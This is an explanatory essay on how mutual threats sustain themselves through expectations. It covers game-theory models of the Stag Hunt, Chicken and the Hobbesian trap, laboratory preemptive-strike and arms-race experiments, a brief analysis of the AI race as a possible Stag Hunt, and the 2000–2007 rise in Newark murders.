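# Mutual threats sustained by expectation: how coercive equilibria form and how they end

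## When each side threatens because it expects the other to

A mutually coercive equilibrium is a standoff in which every party keeps threatening the others because it expects them to keep threatening it, although all of them would prefer that nobody made threats. The parties may be gangs, firms, governments, or programs that bargain on their owners' behalf. They need not be cruel or stupid, because each may be responding sensibly to what it expects of the others. Together, these responses produce the situation that everyone expected. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

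Suppose two firms make similar machines, and each holds patents that the other probably infringes. The first makes it known that it will sue unless the second pays for a licence, although a lawsuit would cost it more than it could hope to recover. This is a *threat*, meaning a declared or understood policy of harming another agent unless it complies, where carrying out the harm would also hurt the threatener or gain it nothing. Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy* that a threat hurts its maker only if it fails, so the first firm bears the expense of a lawsuit only if the second refuses to pay.

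The second firm knows that once it has refused to pay, suing does the first firm no good, so it has no obvious reason to believe the threat. Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* distinguishes capable threats from credible ones. A threat is capable if its target would rather keep the status quo than have the threat carried out, and credible if the threatener would prefer carrying it out to giving way. The patent threat is capable but not credible.

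An agent can repair that with a *commitment*, a step that binds it to a future action even if it would later prefer to do otherwise. The firm might pay lawyers a non-refundable fee to sue every infringer automatically. Slantchev gives the example of Hernán Cortés, who beached his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of self-binding central to the study of bargaining.

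For a driver who expects oncoming cars to keep right, keeping right is the *best response*, the choice that serves an agent best given what it expects the others to do. When every agent's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, the strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, and no agent gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Everyone keeping right is one equilibrium, and everyone keeping left is another. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that players cannot all go on believing a forecast of their behavior that is not an equilibrium, because at least one of them would want to depart from it.

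An equilibrium need not be good for the agents in it. Both firms would be richer if they dropped their claims and saved the legal fees. Economists call this a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. A *self-fulfilling expectation* can keep the firms from making this change. Such an expectation is a belief about what others will do that leads agents to act in ways that make it true. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) takes an example from Thucydides. In his account, neither Athens nor Sparta wanted the Peloponnesian War, but they ended up fighting it because each became convinced that it was coming and wanted to move first.

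### One game worked through

A payoff table can represent the patent quarrel. Each firm chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep threatening to sue or to refrain. The first number in each cell is the first firm's payoff, and the second is the second firm's.

| | Second firm refrains | Second firm threatens |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm refrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First firm threatens** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

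If neither firm threatens the other, they share know-how and get 4 each. A firm that threatens alone collects licence fees but loses the cooperation and must pay its lawyers, so it gets 3. Its defenceless rival gets 0. If both threaten, each has something to trade against the other's claims, but the lawyers take most of the profit and each firm gets 1.

Both firms refraining from threats is a Nash equilibrium, because a firm that switched to threatening would lower its payoff from 4 to 3. Both threatening is also a Nash equilibrium, the mutually coercive one, because a firm that stopped threatening alone would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. Each firm would gain 3 if both stopped, but neither can bring that about alone.

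The first firm's better choice therefore depends on the probability, *p*, that it assigns to the second firm refraining. Refraining yields 4*p* on average, and threatening yields 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Refraining is at least as good as threatening exactly when *p* is at least one half. If the firm puts the chance of restraint at 60 percent, it expects 2.4 from refraining and 2.2 from threatening, so it refrains. At 40 percent, the same firm with the same tastes and resources expects 1.6 from refraining and 1.8 from threatening, so it threatens.

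The figure of one-half comes from these particular payoffs. Myerson analyzes a game with the same structure in which two friendly players get 50 each, two aggressive players get 20 each, and a lone aggressor gets 40 while its victim gets nothing. In that game, being friendly is a best response only if the other player is friendly with probability of at least two thirds, so the good outcome requires more trust. He imagines two islands whose inhabitants play this game in pairs every day. Custom leads people to expect friendliness on one island and aggression on the other. The islanders have the same preferences and opportunities, but the second island is poor, and anyone there who is friendly cuts their own payoff from 20 to 0.

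Some economists have proposed never predicting an equilibrium when another one is better for everyone. That rule would exclude the second island. Myerson rejects it because it would hide the social pathologies that need explaining. His view has a long history. Baliga and Sjöström read Thomas Hobbes's state of nature as a game of this kind, in which Hobbes thought war was more likely than peace, even though peace is better for everyone.

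The bad equilibrium can also be useful, which complicates the case for eliminating it. Myerson has his players first play a different game, in which a player gains 20 by turning aggressive on a friendly partner, and then play the game with the two equilibria. Suppose they expect to be friendly in the second game only if both were friendly in the first. A player who turns aggressive in the first game then gains 20 but loses 30 in the second, getting 20 instead of 50, so both stay friendly throughout. The prospect of mutual aggression keeps them friendly, and as long as it does, neither suffers the aggression.

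### Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists call the patent game a Stag Hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. People often confuse it with two other games, and small changes to the payoffs can turn one into another. The table gives one side's payoffs in each game. The last column shows how much that side gains by threatening instead of refraining if it expects the other to threaten with probability *q*.

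| | Both refrain | Threatens alone | Refrains against a threat | Both threaten | Gain from threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2*q* − 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2*q* |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, threatening raises a side's payoff by 1 whatever the other side does, so the choice doesn't depend on expectations. A firm would threaten even if it were certain that its rival would not. Both sides therefore threaten, and each ends with 1 when both could have had 4.

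Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* notes that players rank the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma but with the last two reversed, so colliding is worse than swerving alone. A threat therefore works against someone likely to yield but backfires against someone who will not.

Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, fit all three games into a single table of payoffs. If a side facing aggression loses more by being passive than by clashing, aggressive acts are *strategic complements*, meaning that each side finds them more attractive the more likely the other is to take them, as in the Stag Hunt. If clashing is worse, they are *strategic substitutes*, less attractive the more likely the other is to take them, and with moderate hostility the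 result is Chicken. The Prisoner's Dilemma appears when a side is so hostile that it prefers aggression whatever the other does. Baliga and Sjöström suspect that scholars of international relations use this game so often partly because it has only one equilibrium, which makes it convenient to analyse.

So only in the Stag Hunt is the expectation of a threat self-fulfilling in the plain sense. Expecting to be threatened makes a side threaten, and its threat bears out what the other side expected. In Chicken the same expectation makes a side back down. Expectations still matter there, since a shared belief about who will give way can confirm itself. Myerson explains property in this manner, with one claimant taking the asset and the other deferring because both expect it. But a shared belief that both will stand firm cannot last, because each would then rather yield. Zagare makes the point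 in general terms: the outcome that is worst for both sides in Chicken is never an equilibrium, so rational players reach it only by miscalculation. (He means fixed choices. If the players choose at random, as they do in one further equilibrium, they will sometimes collide by bad luck.)

Chicken still has a problem of its own, which is the timing of commitments. Slantchev works through a crisis between two states in which a lone escalator gains 1 and its opponent loses 1, while joint escalation makes both lose 5. In the equilibrium where both states randomize, each escalates with probability one fifth, both escalate 4 percent of the time, and each state's expected payoff is −0.2. If one state first commits visibly to escalating and can no longer back down, the other does best to yield, and the committed state's expected payoff rises to 1. But the opponent could reason the same way, and if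 both commit before either sees what the other has done, both lose 5. Waiting to see the other's move is also unattractive because, as DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, a party known to adjust to the other's demand invites a larger one.

The label "challenge" doesn't show whether fear of a challenge provokes one or deters it. One would also need to know the payoffs, or at least what the parties believe them to be. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016), a challenge is a commitment to start a conflict unless the opponent makes a concession. Such challenges are substitutes, meaning that each side is less inclined to make one if it expects the other to, when conflict is damaging enough or moving first brings little advantage.

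Many people describe the race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, as a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Racing is not a threat in the sense defined above, but it has the same structure. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong forum post by a philosophy teacher, disputes this description. It sets the value of a mutual pause at zero. A country that builds alone either wins and gains *W*, or loses control of its system, in which case everyone loses *D*. Building alone is better than a mutual pause only if the probability of disaster is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, this threshold is 10 percent. Above the threshold, the race is a Stag Hunt. Each side would pause if it were sure the other would, but would build if it expected the other to build,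 because it would then face the danger anyway and might as well try to win. One reader objected that victory might be as good as disaster is bad, for instance to a leader who hoped it would bring a vastly longer life. The threshold would then be 50 percent.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, reach a similar result with a richer model, in which one state may be ahead and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When states think the harm from a catastrophe is small relative to the benefit of winning, mutual racing is the only stable outcome, especially if they are evenly matched. When they think the harm is greater, a mutual pause also becomes stable, though each still fears that the other will race. When they think it is greater still, each pauses whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues think the scope for a pause is small now but growing.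 Neither model establishes how governments actually weigh catastrophe against winning, and the conclusion depends on that. The distinction matters for policy because a treaty in a Prisoner's Dilemma needs penalties strong enough to change the payoffs, whereas a treaty in a Stag Hunt mainly needs to let each side see that the other is complying.

### What to ask of a standoff

We have no table of payoffs for real adversaries, so it helps to ask of any case what each side expects the others to do, why no side stops threatening on its own, and what changes those expectations.

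Saying that two parties are in equilibrium assumes that each is right about the other's strategy. DiGiovanni, who writes about bargaining between advanced AI systems, thinks this is a very strong assumption when agents can choose among many conditional commitments and have reasons not to learn about each other's commitments. He would ask what each party believes and how it came to believe it. That seems like good advice for studying gangs and governments too. Two sides may each threaten because of a mistaken belief about the other, and correcting the mistake might then be enough to end the threats.

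A side's reason for continuing to threaten depends on the structure of the conflict. It may continue because disarming alone would leave it exposed, as in the Stag Hunt, or because threatening is its better choice whatever the other side does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, it may have committed itself to the threat and be unable to withdraw it.

Myerson argues that on the poor island in his example, only someone whom people recognise as a leader or authority could change everyone's expectations at once. Even a leader has to propose an arrangement that is itself an equilibrium, because if some people could gain by breaking it while the rest complied, they would, and the leader's appeal would fail.

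## Two armed neighbours who attack out of fear

A householder hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be glad for the burglar to leave. But each knows that the other might shoot, if only out of fear. Each may also wonder whether his own fear is visible to the other, and this reasoning has no obvious stopping point.

Schelling (1958), writing about nuclear forces in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears really multiply. Suppose there is a small chance that one side simply wants to attack. Could each side's fear of the other's fear turn that into a large chance of a war that both would rather avoid, even if both calculate correctly?

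In Schelling's first attempt at a model, each side's worry about the other's worries did not gradually raise the danger of war. In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both attack at once. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. Each side also has a fixed probability of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and both sides know both probabilities. If each probability is 0.2, a side that waits expects 0.64 and a side that attacks expects 0.4, so both wait. If one side's probability is above 0.5, the other does better to attack at once, and the first side foresees this and attacks too. So either the danger stays at its original level or war becomes certain.

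Schelling noticed that fear feeds on itself if an armed burglar and an armed homeowner shoot from nervousness instead of calculation, because each man's trembling frightens the other. He found that warning systems can have a similar effect on governments that do calculate. A radar crew can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and with given equipment it can reduce one error only by making more of the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly tell its crews to react to weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to launch by mistake, which gives its opponent reason to react to weaker evidence too. Both become more dangerous although neither has decided to attack. Two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building have the same problem. They would be safer if both were slower to shoot, but neither can check how long the other will hesitate.

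### A model of the Hobbesian trap

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each side knows how much it dislikes aggression but not how much the other side does. This uncertainty makes fear spread by degrees, even without faulty radar.

Two leaders choose at the same moment whether to attack or stay peaceful. Attacking can mean entering a disputed territory or buying new weapons. A leader who attacks bears a personal cost, *c*. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings a gain, *m*, and staying peaceful while the opponent attacks brings a loss, *d*. The table gives one leader's payoffs.

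| | The other attacks | The other stays peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | −*c* | *m* − *c* |
| **Stay peaceful** | −*d* | 0 |

Each leader knows their own *c* but not the other's. Both know that costs are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, *C*. Baliga and Sjöström assume that *m* is smaller than *d*, so a surprise attack hurts its victim more than it helps the attacker. (They write µ for *m* and c̄ for *C*.)

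A leader whose cost is below *m* attacks whatever the other does, and one whose cost is above *d* never attacks. Leaders in between want to match the other side, so their choice depends on what they expect it to do.

Let *q* be the probability that the other side attacks. Staying peaceful yields −*dq* on average. Attacking yields *m*(1 − *q*) − *c*, because the gain comes only if the other side is peaceful. Attacking is therefore the better choice when *c* is below *m*(1 − *q*) + *dq*, which is the same as

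*m* + (*d* − *m*)*q*.

This threshold rises with *q*, so attacks are strategic complements.

Since costs are spread evenly up to *C*, the share of leaders below the threshold is the threshold divided by *C*. In equilibrium, that share must equal the probability that everyone expected:

*q* = [*m* + (*d* − *m*)*q*] / *C*, which gives *q* = *m* / (*C* − *d* + *m*).

The formula holds when *d* lies between *m* and *C*. If *C* = 10 and *m* = 1, one leader in ten has a cost below 1 and attacks regardless. The formula then gives *q* = 1/7 when *d* = 4 and *q* = 1/2 when *d* = 9. Both cases have the same number of born aggressors, but when *d* = 9, surprise is more damaging and another four leaders in ten attack only out of fear. The chance that both sides stay peaceful drops from 73 percent to 25 percent.

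The spread of fear can be traced in steps. At the first step, only the born aggressors attack. The second step adds the leaders who would attack out of fear of them, the third adds those who would attack out of fear of that larger group, and so on. The table shows the percentage of leaders who attack at each step.

| | *d* = 4 | *d* = 9 | *d* = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born aggressors | 10 | 10 | 10 |
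| After one round of fear | 13 | 18 | 20 |
| After two rounds | 13.9 | 24.4 | 30 |
| After three rounds | 14.2 | 29.5 | 40 |
| In the end | 14.3 | 50 | 100 |

When *d* = 4, the later rounds add almost no attackers. When *d* = 11, which is more than the highest possible cost, each round adds as many attackers as the one before until everyone attacks. This happens because even the leader who most dislikes aggression would attack if certain of being attacked. Everyone still attacks if *m* falls to 0.1, when only one leader in a hundred is a born aggressor.

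Schelling's model jumped from peace to certain war because every calculating leader would attack at the same level of danger. In this model, that level differs from leader to leader, so each increase in danger leads only a few more of them to attack.

Unlike the patent quarrel, this game has only one equilibrium, so a promise that everyone will be peaceful would be wrong even if widely believed, and some leaders would know this from their own case. The single equilibrium depends on the even spread of costs. If nearly all leaders had much the same cost, there could be several equilibria again. Reducing the fighting requires changing the payoffs or what the sides know about each other.

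*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), a theoretical paper, distinguishes between doubt about an adversary's aims or strength, errors in observing what the adversary does, and doubt about what the adversary has observed or how far it trusts you. The Hobbesian trap, where the sides meet once, involves only doubt about aims. In Schelling's case of the radar crews, the sides can also make errors of observation, which a frank talk about intentions would not correct.

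### What talk can do

Even if most leaders want peace, they can't reliably reassure each other just by saying so, because every leader wants the other side to stay peaceful, including those who plan to attack it. If saying "Dove" reliably calmed the other side, aggressors would say it too, and leaders who heard it would learn nothing about whether the other side planned to attack.

Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can still help even when it is unenforceable and lying carries no direct penalty. In their equilibrium, the toughest and the most peaceable leaders say "Dove", while those in the middle, who are fairly tough but don't want a war, say "Hawk". If both leaders say "Hawk", both stay peaceful, because an aggressor would have said "Dove". If the messages differ, both attack. If both say "Dove", the peaceable leaders stay peaceful and the toughest attack, so a peaceable leader still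 runs some risk.

Saying "Hawk" makes the other side more likely to attack overall, but it removes all doubt about whether the attack is coming. Leaders in the middle say it because they most value knowing whether an attack is coming, since their best choice depends on it. Saying "Hawk" separates them from the leaders who say "Dove", so fear can no longer spread through them from the toughest leaders to the mildest.

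When *C* = 10, *d* = 11 and *m* = 0.1, everyone attacks if nobody speaks. With communication, the equations have a solution in which about 20 percent of leaders are the toughest kind, 4 percent say "Hawk" and 76 percent are peaceable. Both sides then stay peaceful about 58 percent of the time. As *m* shrinks towards zero, the chance of peace can get arbitrarily close to 100 percent. When *m* is large, the scheme fails because no message from a side that probably wants to attack could make it wise to trust that side.

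Ordinary people seem unlikely to find this equilibrium, but talking may reduce aggression even if they don't. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested a version of the game in a laboratory, with payoffs that made mutual aggression the only equilibrium without talk. Participants who could exchange messages beforehand chose the aggressive option less often.

### Provocateurs and voters

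An outsider's talk can have the opposite effect. Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist in one of the two countries, country A, who enjoys aggression for its own sake and knows how A's leader feels about aggression. The extremist can only make a public gesture. Their real-world example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada.

The extremist makes the gesture only when A's leader would otherwise stay peaceful but would attack if frightened enough. Country B understands this, so it takes the gesture as a sign that A is about to attack and prepares to attack first. A's leader expects this and attacks. If the extremist keeps quiet, B still cannot rule out an attack, because an extremist has no need to provoke a leader who already intends to attack.

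With *C* = 10, *m* = 1 and *d* = 9, each side attacks half the time if there is no extremist. With an extremist, A attacks 82 percent of the time and B about 76 percent. The extremist makes the gesture in only about 13 percent of cases, so much of the increase in attacks arises because B is suspicious when the extremist does not make it.

Each side expects the other to respond to the gesture, so a side that ignored it alone would leave itself open. People often say that terrorism works only if its targets respond, and that they could choose not to, but here the two sides would have to make that choice together.

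Khan also tested this in experiments where a third party recommended an action to the players. Aggression rose in some versions, but never by a statistically significant amount. Khan suggests the players may have ignored the recommendations, or may have thought the peaceful option was safe.

Voters can also keep a leader in the trap. Baliga and Sjöström describe an extension in which citizens support a leader only if they would have made the same choice themselves. Leaders who need the support of the typical, fearful citizen are gentle with peaceful neighbours and harsh with threatening ones. The most warlike regimes fall between dictatorship and full democracy, where a leader loses office only by staying peaceful while the other side attacks.

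### Forces that survive a first strike

Another remedy is to make surprise attacks less useful. If a country's forces can survive an attack and hit back, the country loses less by waiting, which lowers *d*, and its enemy gains less by striking first, which lowers *m*. With *C* = 10, lowering *d* from 9 to 4 and *m* from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the probability of attack from 1/2 to 1/13.

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued that a force that can survive an attack also helps against accidents, false alarms and deliberate mischief. A government that could still retaliate after an attack has less reason to act on a doubtful radar signal.

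Schelling noticed that this can make a first strike easier under a lower limit on missiles, contrary to ordinary ideas about disarmament. Suppose a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile destroys its target half the time. If both sides own 200, an attacker can fire one at each target and expect to leave only 100. If both own 400, an attacker would have to fire two at each target to leave 100, which would take 800 missiles when it has only 400.

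A country may even gain by weakening its own ability to surprise others. In one example from Schelling's model, a calm country has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally and its erratic neighbour has a 60 percent chance. The calm country expects a payoff of 0.2 from attacking and 0.12 from waiting, so it attacks. The neighbour anticipates this and attacks too, and both get 0. If the calm country could not achieve surprise, it would expect 0 from attacking and 0.08 from waiting, so it would wait and be slightly better off. Schelling compares the two countries to distrustful business partners with separate padlocks on a shared vault, where if one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

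### Experiments with nothing to win

Real wars usually offer the winner something, which makes it hard to tell whether an attacker acted out of fear or greed. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes an experiment that removed the prize. Two strangers each received 1,500 yen and a button on a screen. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, made the other person lose 1,000 yen and disabled the other button. If neither pressed within the time limit, both kept all their money.

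Nobody could make money by pressing the button, but a spiteful person might enjoy finishing 900 yen ahead. The researchers therefore ran a version in which only one person had a working button and so had nothing to fear. Almost half the participants pressed when both people could, but only one of 26 did when the other person could not. This also rules out the possibility that people will press any button an experimenter gives them.

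Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes the fear as having no reasonable basis because neither player has an incentive to attack. This seems unfair to the participants. If each player is equally likely to be quicker when both try to press, pressing is the better choice whenever the chance of an attack is above 18 percent. Almost half of the participants pressed, so those who feared an attack were right to.

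Later experiments changed the stakes. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports one with 176 students at Hokkaido University, in which the victim lost 500 yen out of 1,000. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) reports another with 399 students, in which the victim lost 400 yen out of 500. The table compares the games between individuals and gives a break-even point for each, calculated in the same way.

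| | Payoff if nobody presses | Payoff to first presser | Payoff to victim | Pressing pays if chance of attack exceeds | Share who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 | 1,400 | 500 | 18% | almost half |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 33% | 19% |
| Mifune and colleagues | 500 | 400 | 100 | 40% | about 40% |

In the 2017 experiment, people who pressed were more frightened than the risk justified, and lost about 42 yen each on average compared with waiting. The model predicts that fewer people will press when victims lose less, which may explain why fewer pressed than in 2013. But the rates don't neatly follow the break-even points. The participants and procedures also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

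When the groups were artificial, people attacked outsiders no more often than members of their own group. The 2017 experiment sorted people by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and exactly 19.3 percent attacked whether or not the partner shared their taste. Men attacked far more often than women, at 30 percent against 5 percent. Nationality did make a difference in *War or peace?*, in which Jing, Gries and colleagues had American, Chinese and Japanese students play against one another. Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than their compatriots, and people who already saw the two countries as competitors attacked more. But *Does the Presence of Immigrants Increase Perceived Threat?*, a preregistered experiment from 2024 with 1,153 Japanese participants, found no significant difference between Japanese and immigrant opponents.

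Mifune and colleagues also had groups of three play as a team. Groups facing a single person attacked most often, at about twice the rate of individuals facing each other. The researchers had expected people to attack more when they faced a group, since groups seem more frightening. The group had three times as much to lose, which may have made its members nervous. Or they may have assumed that a lone opponent would be terrified and strike first, which would be the burglar's problem taken one step further. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

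### Arms, secrecy and trade

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let pairs of players earn money over many rounds. In any round, one player could strike the other, who then lost all past earnings and most future ones and could never strike back. The researchers used four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of the other player's spite, and trust. Players showed no pure spite but strongly feared it in each other, and in some conditions as many as 80 percent struck. Where trust grew, hostility fell considerably.

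Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons. The 228 students in Melbourne played in pairs for 13 rounds. In each round, a player earned AU$1.70 to AU$3.40 from lotteries and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. A strike cost AU$1.50 and ruined the player with fewer rockets, or both players if they had the same number. Equal stocks therefore represented forces that survive a first strike.

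Players armed even though striking never earned money. A calculating player would not strike in the last round, and so would need no rockets for it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so such a player would never arm at all.

| Version | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Each sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Rockets hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
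| Half-rocket lead, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

When players could see each other's rockets and started with equal numbers, nobody struck while stocks were equal. In 17 pairs one player got ahead, and in 13 of those that player struck, usually at once. In 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round and stayed at peace to the end. This is decent evidence that the ability to retaliate deters attack, but the peace was expensive. Players in the pairs without a strike spent an average of AU$10.38 each on weapons, out of a possible AU$12.

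When asked afterwards why they had armed, 82 percent of those who bought rockets in the two versions with an equal start cited insurance or security, and fewer than 5 percent said they wanted to attack. Three players did attack in the final round, when doing so could only cost them money. So there was some spite, and in the Hobbesian trap a little spite is enough to lead players to attack out of fear.

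Hiding the rockets cut strikes sharply, although players bought about as many. In 16 pairs one player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and none of those pairs fought. The result fits Baliga and Sjöström's warning about arms inspections. They imagine a small country facing a strong one that may be greedy or fearful. A greedy power attacks if it is confident that the small country is unarmed, and a fearful one attacks if it is confident that the country is armed. Doubt may restrain both, provided that enough doubt to deter the greedy power doesn't alarm the fearful one. An inspection would then remove the doubt and lead one type or the other to attack. The laboratory players had no resources to seize, so they presumably held back for the simpler reason that a strike might ruin them too.

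In the version with trade, the pair could also divide AU$7 each round if their demands were compatible, and they nearly always split it evenly. Strikes fell from 70 to 27 percent, since attacking now meant losing a useful partner, but spending on rockets did not fall. The stakes in all these games are tiny, and evidence from homicide is a better guide to what people do when they might die.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, studied a related setting in which a declining power had to decide whether to accept a rising power's offer or fight before the balance shifted against it. Communication, repeated play and letting the rising power commit itself to future offers each made fighting less likely.

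Halevy's *Preemptive Strikes* reports five studies in which raising the risk of attack led more people to strike first, while the emotion of fear had no consistent relation to striking. This complicates the idea that frightened people need calming down, since these attacks may come more from an estimate of danger than from Schelling's trembling hands. Anger and disgust had no consistent effect either. Recalling a personal experience of hope did reduce attacks, and so did thinking about what makes other people trustworthy.

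## Killing first in Newark

Newark, New Jersey, had 58 murders in 2000 and 105 in 2006. At the national rate it would have had 16. In *Peaceable Kingdoms and War Zones*, O'Flaherty and Sethi (2010) argue that many of the killers were trying to protect themselves, so the expectation of murder was leading to more murders. They adapt Baliga and Sjöström's model of fear to quarrels between people who can choose how well to arm themselves.

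Gunfire in the city did not increase along with murders. In the table, a shooting is any incident in which someone fired a gun, even if the bullet hit no one. The last two columns come from O'Flaherty and Sethi's breakdown of police records.

| Year | Murders | Shootings (approx.) | Share of hits that killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 58 | 603 | 14% |
| 2001 | 95 | 565 | 19% |
| 2002 | 67 | 532 | 17% |
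| 2003 | 83 | 572 | 17% |
| 2004 | 94 | 656 | 19% |
| 2005 | 98 | 701 | 21% |
| 2006 | 105 | 690 | 21% |
| 2007 | 99 | 549 | 24% |

Gun murders doubled from 41 in 2000 to 84 in 2007, although there were fewer shootings in 2007 than in 2000. Shooters aimed at people more often and hit them more often, but about three quarters of the rise came from hits being more likely to kill. Autopsies and police logs suggest that attackers fired more shots, used larger-calibre guns, and either aimed better or stood closer. O'Flaherty and Sethi put little trust in the exact estimates of how much each change contributed, because autopsy reports distinguished one wound from several but did not count the shots.

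Nearly all the additional victims were black men, whose deaths rose from 40 in 2000 to 83 in 2006. Deaths among everyone else rose from 18 to 22. Police attributed 36 murders to "disputes" in 2006, up from 3 in 2000, and formal gang wars explained only a small proportion. This suggests that private feuds were common, though some of the increase in disputes may only mean that detectives were recording more motives. Murders with no known motive fell from 27 to 11 over the same years.

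### Why fear makes people better armed

In O'Flaherty and Sethi's main example, two people have a quarrel and each is equally likely to get the first shot. If that shot doesn't kill, the other person shoots back, and then the quarrel is over. Each can go unarmed, use a weapon that kills 20 percent of the time, or pay for one that kills 60 percent of the time. The heavier "weapon" can also stand for practice, or for the nerve to walk up close. These are one person's chances of dying:

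| | Opponent has the lighter weapon | Opponent has the heavier weapon |
|---|---|---|
| **Unarmed** | 20% | 60% |
| **Lighter weapon** | 18% | 54% |
| **Heavier weapon** | 14% | 42% |

A heavier weapon protects its owner because a dead opponent cannot shoot back. Switching from a lighter weapon lowers the risk of death by 4 percentage points against a lightly armed opponent and by 12 points against a heavily armed one. The example counts death as a loss of 20 and sets the price of the heavier weapon at 1, so the extra safety is worth 0.8 in the first case and 2.4 in the second. People who care only about survival will therefore buy the heavier weapon if they expect their opponent to have it, and otherwise keep the lighter one.

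The risk of prison and a guilty conscience deter people from killing, and anything they would gain from the death offsets this. As in Baliga and Sjöström's model, people know this balance only for themselves, and a few would kill without being afraid of anyone. Weak enforcement lowers the risk of prison for everybody, so more people would do so, and fear of them then spreads in rounds as before.

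When the average cost of killing is 1.03 in this example, the city can settle into a fairly calm equilibrium, in which about 4 percent of people use the heavier weapon and a third of quarrels end in a death. (Real quarrels are far less deadly, so only the pattern matters.) When the average falls to 1.02, the calm equilibrium no longer exists. Almost everyone takes the heavier weapon, and 84 percent of quarrels end in a death. Shootings per quarrel drop slightly, from about 1.5 to 1.4, because fewer victims survive to return fire. Newark likewise had more murders without more shooting.

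Raising the average cost of killing back to 1.03 would not end the violence, because the violent equilibrium is also possible there. In this example, that equilibrium disappears only when the average rises a little above 3. In real cities, people also keep the guns and skills they have acquired, which makes the violence harder to end. A city may therefore need to add far more enforcement to end the violence than it lost when the violence began.

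Most places are far from such a tipping point, because hardly anyone in them is close to deciding to arm. O'Flaherty and Sethi call these places "peaceable kingdoms" and use "war zones" for places where small changes have large effects. They think this difference is one reason studies that average over many cities or states often find that arrests and imprisonment do little to prevent murder.

### What else changed

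Enforcement weakened. In Essex County, which contains Newark, arrests per murder fell from 0.60 in 2000 to 0.42 in 2006, while the rest of the state stayed at around 0.9. Newark lost 8 percent of its police officers over those years, and the number of state prisoners from the county fell by 15 percent between 2001 and 2006.

O'Flaherty and Sethi applied earlier researchers' estimates to these three changes. The largest estimates predict about 89 murders in 2006, close enough to the actual 105 that the difference could be chance. The smallest predict about 67, which leaves 38 murders unexplained. These results are consistent with either a large spiral of fear or almost none. Even the prediction of 89 isn't clear evidence against the theory, because the earlier estimates may already include some killings that people committed out of fear.

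Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Surveys and hospital records show no growth in drug use up to the middle of the period, and the gap between wholesale and street prices in northern New Jersey narrowed on average, leaving less money to fight over. If guns had become easier to get, they should have been used in a larger share of suicides, but they were not. Unemployment rose only slightly, from 8.0 percent in 2000 to 8.3 percent in 2006.

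The demographic evidence is harder to dismiss. The number of Black male victims aged 30 or over rose from 9 to 30, which O'Flaherty and Sethi think fits the return of former prisoners better than a wave of violent teenagers. But the number of victims aged 12 to 18 also rose, from 4 to 14. And returning prisoners could have raised the murder rate just by being more willing to kill, without leading anyone else to kill out of fear.

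Several other New Jersey cities had increases at least as large, but nearby New York City did not. One possible reason, which O'Flaherty and Sethi call pure speculation, is that in 1998 New Jersey began housing gang members together in one prison, where they may have made contacts who could supply better guns. Cruces (2010), in *Comment on "Peaceable Kingdoms and War Zones"*, suggests organised crime as another possible reason. Gangs fighting to consolidate the drug trade could have raised the murder rate, and a dominant gang could later have lowered it because visible violence hurts the drug trade.

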